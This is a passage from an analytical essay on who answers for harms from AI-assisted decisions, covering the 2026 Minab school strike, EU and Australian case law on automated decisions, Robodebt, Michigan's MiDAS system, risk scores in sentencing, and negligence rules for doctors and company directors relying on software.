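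Maven included Claude, but accounts of what the model did conflict. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Defense One describes it as an add-on that links Maven's other parts and makes them easier to operate. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that a different model, xAI's Grok, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that American forces attacked within 96 hours.

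None of this shows that Claude, or any other AI system, helped choose the school. According to Albergotti's sources, the base was probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Marta Bo similarly wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause.

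A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 complicated this account. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon inquiry traced the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. The partisan newsletter of Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staff cuts to the list and says that Bloomberg relied on officials involved in the unreleased review. The newsletter's headline goes too far, because both summaries give excessive trust in AI as one of several causes, and that trust is a fault in the people who placed it.

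The September findings needn't contradict what officials said in March. The database was wrong before any model processed it, but staff may have assumed that software that replaced hours of human analysis had also checked the data. Or the investigators may have learned something new after March. The finding as summarised also doesn't specify which system people trusted or what output it gave them.

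Bo writes that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt the user to bring in newer imagery. If Maven did process the entry and someone had left these functions off, the mistake would, on her account, belong to the people who configured the software, and it would make little sense to ask whether a human or the AI was at fault.

### Who answers for the strike

Each of the main descriptions of the strike, or of the campaign it belonged to, makes different people answerable:

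| Description | Who answers | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Cooper: humans make the final decisions | Whoever approved the strike | The DIA, the suppliers and whoever set the pace |
| Officials in March: human error | Analysts and officers who missed the change | Commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: a human made the final call | An unnamed person in the military | Anthropic and the other suppliers |
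| Bloomberg's sources: old data, late imagery and over-reliance on AI | Those who let the data age and those who trusted the software | Perhaps the superiors who told them to trust it |
| Crootof: a deeply flawed targeting process | The Pentagon's leaders | The person who approved the strike, and the contractors |
| Woodcock and Dorsey: AI turned stale data into attacks faster | The institutions that kept the data and sped up its use | Mostly the suppliers |

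Cooper, who heads Central Command, was talking about the whole campaign. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) describes the video in which he made the statement. The video came out on the day The New York Times reported the preliminary findings about the school. If we take his statement literally, his own subordinates are answerable, because officers at Central Command created the coordinates. But the person who makes the final decision may know less about a building than people earlier in the process, as the analyst's 2019 note shows.

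A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at the same time and much of the list existed before the war, so we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on the school. But there was probably little time that day to make checks that others had neglected for years.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as telling Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought his company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he can't know this if he doesn't know how the model was used. This objection is a little too strong. He had some reason to believe that a person gave the order, because nothing published about the strike suggests that software launched the missiles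 by itself. But he couldn't know whether that person was able to judge the target. If the principle is satisfied either way, then obeying it shows only that Claude did not fire the missiles.

Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accuses Amodei of shifting blame to an unnamed "human". The accusation is fair if Claude helped to select or rank the school as a target. If Claude played no part in the strike, Anthropic has no blame to shift, but it would still have to account for supplying a model to a campaign whose details it cannot see.

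The officials who blamed human error had a precedent. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. That mistake happened without AI, and the school could have stayed on the list in 2026 without AI too. But "human error" only rules out AI as the cause. It could refer to the analyst who never updated the database, the managers who accepted the backlog or the commander who was in a hurry, and these people deserve very different amounts of blame.

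Crootof wants to move the discussion away from the technology. She points out that the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out, then scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts under Hegseth. Evidence supported the plan. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the ones in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Her argument has the advantage of not depending on whether Maven nominated the school. Either way, the Pentagon had an obligation to check, and it had dismissed people whose work was to prevent this kind of mistake.

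Crootof's argument is less useful for deciding what individuals did wrong. The families cannot get an explanation from a "process", and someone had to approve the strike and decide how much checking was enough. She also says little about what the suppliers owe, beyond noting that military contractors don't bear the cost of defects in their products.

Woodcock and Dorsey agree that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. They argue that AI speeds the use of such intelligence in attacks, leaving people less chance to question it. In their view, people use the pauses that software removes from targeting to doubt, verify and consider the law. They also expect AI to make responsibility harder to trace, because reconstructing what information was available and who ignored it becomes difficult.

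This explains why an old problem could become more deadly, but nobody has established the facts needed to show that it happened at Minab. If the school's entry went from the DIA to Central Command by the usual route, AI did not spread it. The speed of the campaign could still have left officers too busy to check. Defense One infers that it did, mainly from the failed check. But checks also failed in 1999, so the failure alone is weak evidence about AI.

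Even a published investigation may not settle whether a system gave its operators wrong information. Scholars still disagree about this in the USS Vincennes case, almost forty years after the incident and despite an official report. Crootof treats it as a case of automation bias, in which the combat system marked an airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues say the system was right and the crew overruled it.

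### What Congress has asked and what the Pentagon has released

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they call unprecedented for such a notable strike. They think senior leaders feared a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities.

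A US official gave CNN another explanation, saying that an independent investigation by an officer from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage. This is partly reasonable, because the DIA's own entry was part of the problem. But it doesn't explain why Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while its forces were still bombing Iran. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

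Members of Congress began asking questions in March. The Associated Press reported that more than 45 senators wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the United States was culpable and what earlier analysis of the building existed. More than 120 House Democrats asked in their own letter, quoted by Common Dreams, whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" This is a better question than whether a human decided, because an officer who approved the strike without checking the target would have to answer no to it.

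The investigating officer reportedly submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a draft defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. Senator Ruben Gallego's office announced a further letter from 25 senators requesting the report and a plan to prevent similar strikes. Most of this pressure has come from Democrats, but Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, has also said that Congress lacks information and expects a full report.

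Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and didn't think "it was us". In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Hegseth said he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon was quicker after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, when it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

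Congress is the kind of forum Bovens has in mind when he defines accountability, and so far nobody has explained the strike to it. Central Command's officers produced the coordinates, and its commander says that humans make the decisions. Central Command also controls the report that could show which humans made them. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to O'Connor, and by early December there were no public reports that it had disciplined anyone.

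## What counts as a decision in public and data protection law

The tenant who lost housing benefit is better placed than the families in Minab, because a benefits tribunal can make the city explain the cut. Lawmakers have also given people affected by software special rights, such as a right to learn how it scored them. Many of these rights apply only if the software made the decision or came close to making it. If the score was a recommendation and the caseworker's click was the decision, the tenant may have only the ordinary appeal.

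### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. People subject to these decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

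The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person between the software and the result. The leading judgment on whether this works is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It concerns SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

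The German court handling her case saw that this could leave her with no one to explain the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because it had made no decision. The lender might have made a decision, but couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Software had produced the score, so the decision was solely automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that too low a score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A credit score is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing one is then prohibited unless an exception applies, and the Court of Justice left the German court to determine whether German law provided a valid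 one.

This makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank clerk review applications, since the decision has already happened when the file reaches the clerk. The clerk still matters indirectly, because a lender whose staff really investigate each application may not draw strongly on the score. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank but not at another, so SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do, which it may not know.

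It's also hard to tell how strongly someone draws on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score blindly, or its staff may have checked each file and found that the score was usually right. The outcomes would differ mainly when the file contradicts the score, so a court should ask what the bank did in those cases.

### Article 22 after SCHUFA

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a case similar to the tenant's. The public employment service used software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups that received different kinds of help. Counsellors had the final say. The court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it was decisive for the grouping, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether it was. The employment service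 both calculated the estimate and acted on it, so the SCHUFA reasoning isn't limited to scores that one company sells to another.

The tenant could therefore argue that the city's risk score was itself a decision, because caseworkers nearly always accepted the letters it triggered. The city would reply that caseworkers were free to reject the letters. But they had to write a justification only when they rejected one, which is good evidence that the score largely determined the outcome.

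Courts can also find that the human involvement was too slight to count. In April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic in most of them. EU data protection authorities had warned in their guidelines that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

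In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice clarified what people can learn once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The tenant would probably want to know that the software matches payroll records by name, which the city could explain in a sentence.

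Even if the tenant loses the argument about Article 22, other parts of the GDPR still apply. Personal data must be accurate, and the organisation using it must be able to show that it complied. The city attached a stranger's wages to the tenant's file, and it can't excuse that by saying a human made the final decision.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU (2026) reproduced the proposed article in a February working text. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" under the existing exceptions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that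 the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording matters because the Court of Justice has interpreted the existing "right" as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

National governments resisted part of this. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May again words the rule as a right, though its explanatory text still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The existing law applies until the two agree. The proposed contract rule would help banks more than the city, which doesn't cut benefits under a contract. Neither the Commission's version nor the May draft defines "decision" more narrowly, so the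 SCHUFA reading would probably hold under either.

### A tax letter that was not a decision

The Court of Justice considered the score's effect on OQ, whereas the majority in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) considered an official's mental process.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked it to waive the interest and discussed payment with an official in Hobart. The official entered some information into a computer-based "template bulk issue letter". The resulting letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was about A$318,000 less than he owed. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time.

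The tax office later told Pintarich that it had sent the letter in error, and it refused to waive most of the interest. He argued that the office had already waived it in the letter and couldn't decide the matter again. The official testified that he had not read the letter before it went out, couldn't explain how the sentence about interest got there, and had made no decision on the waiver. He had believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to make one.

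Pintarich lost by two to one, although all three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured him. The majority held that an official makes a decision only by reaching a conclusion through a "mental process" and then expressing it outwardly. Nobody had concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown what they had sent by saying they had meant something else. In his view, if the official had dictated the letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake because he hadn't read it, the letter would still have been his decision. Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. He also wrote that the legal idea of a decision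 "cannot be static", because machines now make some decisions without any human mental input. He doubted the majority's view that such cases were unlikely to arise often.

Kerr's view seems better for people who receive official letters. They can read the letter but cannot know what the official was thinking, and the agency is in the best position to check its own templates. The majority's rule lets an agency benefit from its own failure to read what it sends. In the majority's favour, the rule spares taxpayers the cost of every clerical error, but an agency could avoid most of that cost by correcting errors before anyone relies on them.

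The majority's rule could also help some people. If the caseworker never considered whether the tenant had been overpaid, the tenant could argue that the city made no decision to cut the benefit and must keep paying it. The city would answer that accepting the letter was a conclusion, however quickly the caseworker reached it. *Pintarich* doesn't establish how much thought is enough, because the official in that case hadn't considered the waiver at all.

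The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), and senators questioned the heads of the tax office about the case (Lian, Accountants Daily). Parliament has dealt with the problem piecemeal. Some Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as the agency's own, including one on the registration of business names that Kerr cited. The federal Attorney-General's Department consulted in late 2024 on a general framework for automated government decisions. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use software to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so organisations will not avoid it by calling the output a recommendation.

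### The caseworker under six laws

Other lawmakers have tried to define how much influence software must have before their rules apply. The table applies six of these definitions to two versions of the caseworker. In the first, he accepts the draft letter with a click. In the second, he calls the payroll company, looks at the tenant's file and then agrees with the draft for his own reasons. The table covers only the wording of the definitions and leaves aside for now whether each law applies to a city's benefits office.

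| Law | Software must | Accepts with a click | Checks, then agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, after SCHUFA | produce a score on which someone "draws strongly" | Probably covered | Probably not |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | decide with "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably covered | Not covered |
| New York City: Local Law 144 of 2021 | "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Covered | Only if the score outweighs each other factor |
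| Colorado: AI Act of 2024, since replaced | be a "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered |
| California: privacy regulations of 2025 | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Covered | Not covered |
| US federal agencies: White House budget office memorandum of 2025 | provide a "principal basis" for the decision | Covered | Perhaps |

The British Act explicitly requires anyone assessing whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision to consider how far profiling produced it, which European courts had to infer. A minister can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. But the same Act, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, relaxed the prohibition on automated decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.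 Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British tenant may therefore find it easier to show that a decision was automated, but gains less legal protection by doing so.

California's definition is the most useful for judging nominal approval. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the software's output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The caseworker who clicked had the authority but did not analyse any other information. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped this, so a business whose human review meets these requirements avoids the rules on automated decisions. Businesses have until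 January 2027 to comply.

New York City's law requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The statute covers scores and recommendations that "substantially assist" a decision. Under the city's regulations, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter gives a score the same weight as an interview, the law doesn't apply.

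The employer also judges how much weight the score had. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer may have used no such tool or may have concluded that its tool didn't assist substantially enough for the law to apply.

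Colorado's 2024 Act had the widest definition, under which a "substantial factor" was anything generated by AI that assisted in making an important decision and could alter its outcome. This would have covered the draft letter even if the caseworker had checked it, since without the letter he would not have looked at the tenant's claim. Businesses objected to the Act's duties, and the legislature postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, covers systems that materially influence such decisions.

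The federal memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, and give affected people a way to appeal. AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid these requirements just by having someone sign. But the memorandum is an instruction to agencies and gives nobody a right to sue. It also leaves agencies to determine the principal basis of a decision. If a caseworker cites both the score and his own phone call, a reviewer would have to work out whether he would have cut the benefit without the score.

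The tenant's main difficulty could be the scope of these laws. An American city's benefits office is outside the New York law because it isn't hiring anyone, outside the California regulations because it isn't a business, and outside the federal memorandum because it isn't a federal agency. Even if the software had done everything in both cases, the tenant would have no rights under any of the three.

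Definitions based on human involvement give an organisation a reason to provide proper review, since that is the lawful way to avoid the stricter rules. But it can get the same benefit by claiming that review took place. Given the evidence that people often defer to recommendations, a reviewer's signature shouldn't be enough to prove it. The city, not the tenant, has the records of how long caseworkers spent on each letter, what they opened and how often they disagreed. Lawmakers could require the city to produce these records, and treat the decision as automated if it can't.

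A broad definition like Colorado's avoids this argument because it applies however carefully the caseworker checked. But it also gives careful and careless offices the same duties, and it covers a lot of ordinary software. These drawbacks are acceptable if the duties are light, such as telling people that AI was involved. For an outright ban, a narrower definition makes more sense.

### Oversight under the AI Act

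The EU's AI Act instead bases its main duties on what a system is for, and high-risk uses include helping public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The city's software would be high-risk even though a caseworker approves every letter. A developer can claim an exemption if its system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, for example by scoring claimants for the risk of overpayment.

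Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Once these rules apply, the tenant could demand an explanation of the system's role in the cut, whether the software had decided or advised.

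This is a better way to treat recommendations, because the duty of oversight applies to the person whose involvement the organisation would otherwise cite to show that it has no duty. Its weakness is that knowing about automation bias doesn't make people good at resisting it. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or require deployers to show how many errors their staff catch. The city might claim to comply if it trained the caseworker and gave him an override button, even if he still had to justify rejections. The tenant could reply that someone who has to defend every rejection to his team leader lacks the necessary authority or support.

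The tenant would also have to wait for the high-risk duties to take effect. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 29 June the Council adopted a law postponing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the city's and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. These dates come from the Council's negotiating mandate, as reported by the business group EACCNY. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty to register systems that developers consider exempt, but the mandate restored it. Registration makes it easier to challenge a developer who claims that its system has no material influence.

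The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the officer's targeting software. The software's list of buildings to bomb therefore doesn't come with the legal right to effective oversight that a benefits letter can have. Article 14 is nonetheless meant to encourage designs such as an interface that shows the age of the evidence. If the developer sold the same software to a police force, the Act could apply to that use.

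### Robodebt

Governments have made large-scale mistakes with such systems, and the legal meaning of "decision" rarely settled the resulting disputes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income benefit claimants reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the claimant didn't produce other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year. For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person would appear to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits without reporting it.

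The scheme needed no AI, and it relied on the false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Staff had once checked such discrepancies, but the government cut most of these checks to save money. Claimants had to disprove the debts, sometimes with years-old payslips.

The government could not have relied on the argument that succeeded in *Pintarich*, because social security law already treated a computer's decision as the department's own. The scheme failed because its evidence was inadequate. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income was not enough to establish that she owed a debt. Having a human approve every letter would not have fixed this, because the evidence would still have been insufficient. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76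 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A royal commission reported in 2023 that, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that averaging was probably unlawful. This made it much easier to establish who was at fault than in most cases involving software. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. They included two former heads of department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both of whom had already left the public service. The royal commission also criticised ministers, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings. Investigators were able to trace responsibility to senior people because they could compel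 them to hand over documents and explain what they had known.

### Michigan's fraud system

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It flagged discrepancies between records from claimants and employers and sent people a questionnaire, often to online accounts they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

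The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the two years in which MiDAS could make them by itself. This provides a rare comparison between decisions with and without a human:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Nearly 10,000 of the false findings had a person somewhere in the process, so human involvement did not reliably prevent errors. Those claimants might have had no protection under a law that applied only to solely automated decisions. The table doesn't prove that human involvement halved the error rate, because people may have handled different kinds of cases from those decided by the system alone.

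They did not need such a law, because under the American constitutional right to due process, the state must give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property, whether a clerk or a computer makes the finding. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating the equivalent right in Michigan's constitution. The state settled for US$20 million, which taxpayers paid. The settlement did not determine which officials had been at fault for letting the system run.

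### Risk scores in sentencing

The influence of a risk score mattered in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

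Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a COMPAS score whose calculation the developer kept secret, and that the score was based on comparisons with groups rather than an individual assessment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons for the sentence, and reports must include a warning to judges about the program's limits. The court found no violation because the judge had cited other factors and said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

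Like SCHUFA's argument about its customers, this reasoning treats the score as one contribution to someone else's decision. But the Court of Justice relied on a finding about how banks normally responded to low scores, whereas the Wisconsin court relied largely on the judge's own account of his reasoning. The judge may have been right, but a person influenced by a score may sincerely believe that it made no difference.

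A better test would compare many sentences. If judges give similar sentences to similar offenders whatever COMPAS predicts, the scores probably have little influence. If sentences rise sharply just above the boundary between medium and high risk, where offenders are nearly alike, the scores are affecting how long people spend in prison. The comparison would not show what happened in Loomis's case, but it would give later defendants better evidence than a judge's memory. To show that a particular score was wrong, defendants would still need access to the program, which the warnings the court ordered do not provide.

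## Negligence, products and speech: private law on harmful outputs

Laws on automated decisions mostly give people explanations and appeals. Someone who wants compensation for a harmful output usually has to sue under private law, which covers disputes between people and companies. Most of its rules are older than computers, so courts have to decide which familiar thing an output resembles, and that choice largely determines who pays.

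| A court treats the output as | Who usually pays | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's instrument | The person or firm that relied on it | Careless use that caused the harm |
| An organisation's own statement | The organisation | Carelessness about its accuracy, and reasonable reliance on it |
| An agent's work | The supplier, its customer or both | That the customer delegated part of its own job, and that the work broke the law |
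| A product | The maker | A defect that caused injury, often without proof of carelessness |
| Ideas or speech | Often nobody | Much more, such as incitement to violence |

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A claim in negligence requires a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. A doctor owes her patient this duty whatever software she uses, so the usual dispute is about breach. In England, she has not breached it if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did (the *Bolam* test of 1957) and that opinion is logically defensible (*Bolitho*, 1997). *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these tests to software that outperforms the average doctor.

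Berz argues that rejecting such software's advice isn't negligent in itself. A doctor could have a duty to follow it only if the software was lawful to use on the patient, a body such as NICE (which issues guidance to England's health service) had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, she could depart from the advice for a good reason, such as evidence that the software performs badly on patients like hers, but unease alone wouldn't be enough.

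One of Berz's examples shows why a test's accuracy doesn't settle what a doctor should do with the result. Suppose that 1 per cent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and a test detects 90 per cent of cancers but also flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 89, so a flagged woman has about a 9 per cent chance of having cancer. A doctor is right not to treat the flag as a diagnosis. But that chance is about nine times what it was before the test, so it would be hard to defend a doctor who ordered no further tests.

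Berz also points out that software can outperform the average doctor without outperforming a particular doctor. This point helps only unusually good doctors, because English law holds the rest to the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, even if their own skills are weaker. Her demand for an explanation is also open to question, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and Chanda and colleagues found that plausible citations could lead doctors to abandon correct answers. Berz replies that drug trials meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while approval of medical AI does not yet offer the same assurance. If so, explanations should become less necessary as testing improves.

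A doctor can also be negligent for following advice. Berz imagines software for detecting brain tumours that misses one, so the doctor doesn't investigate further and the patient suffers irreversible harm. Relying on the software would normally be reasonable if NICE had recommended it, but might not be if the patient belonged to a group nobody had tested it on, or if other evidence pointed to a tumour. When a mistake could be fatal and the software gives no intelligible reason for its output, the doctor may have to check the output by conventional means.

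Under these rules, a doctor who overrules an endorsed system has to explain why, while one who follows it usually doesn't. The experiments with mock jurors suggested that doctors have an incentive to agree with the system, and these rules add to it.

Patients often lose negligence cases because they can't prove what happened. Missing records can help a patient if the defendant had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), nobody had a duty to preserve the missing call log, and the court drew no inference in the claimant's favour. Berz would apply the same principle to a hospital that doesn't record what its software recommended and how the doctor responded. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic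 logs for at least six months, which is short given that an English patient normally has three years to sue for an injury.

### Software whose basis a doctor can review

American law leaves some medical software unregulated only if doctors can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, and must not analyse scans or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

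The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version generally expected exempt software to offer several options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still considers software for urgent decisions unsuitable for the exemption, because a doctor may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. If the FDA regulated targeting software, the officer's three minutes per entry would be a strong argument against exempting it.

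This is a sensible condition for calling something a tool, but it concerns what the developer intends the software to allow. A hospital can buy exempt software and then give its doctors too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption also covers only regulation, so an injured patient can still sue. The developer would say that it had shown the doctor the basis for the recommendation, and the patient's lawyer would ask the doctor why she hadn't read it. The exemption may therefore shift blame towards the doctor, which is fair only if the hospital gave her time to read it.

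### Company directors and their experts

Directors also act on advice they can't fully check, and the law protects them generously. Under the American business judgment rule, courts uphold a board's decision if the directors acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest and informed themselves with reasonable care. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher (2024) asks what happens when much of that information comes from AI.

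If AI is a technical tool like a spreadsheet, the directors must make sure it is good enough and use it properly, and the decision is entirely theirs. If it resembles an expert, they may have a further defence. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or from "any other person" whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom they reasonably believe to be competent. German courts demand more. In a case about an unlawful increase in a company's capital, the directors said they had relied on a lawyer. The court held that they should have checked for themselves whether his advice was plausible.

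Langenbucher thinks AI fits neither description. A director can ask a human expert why the chief executive's looks should affect the company's share price, and judge the answer. A model that finds such a correlation may not provide a causal explanation. Directors don't always need one. If AI suggests an idea for a new antibiotic, the board can treat the chance of error as a business risk. But if it proposes a new board member and the directors agree despite their doubts, it is less clear that they have made the decision themselves.

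The Delaware statute protects reliance on persons, so on its wording, directors who consult a model directly don't get the expert defence. Calling the model a tool leaves them with more responsibility here. But the statute also covers reports from officers, so directors could easily avoid this by asking the finance director to put the model's forecast in a report. A court should then ask whether the finance director examined the forecast or merely passed it on.

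Delaware allows companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many do, so shareholders usually bear the resulting loss.

### Air Canada's chatbot

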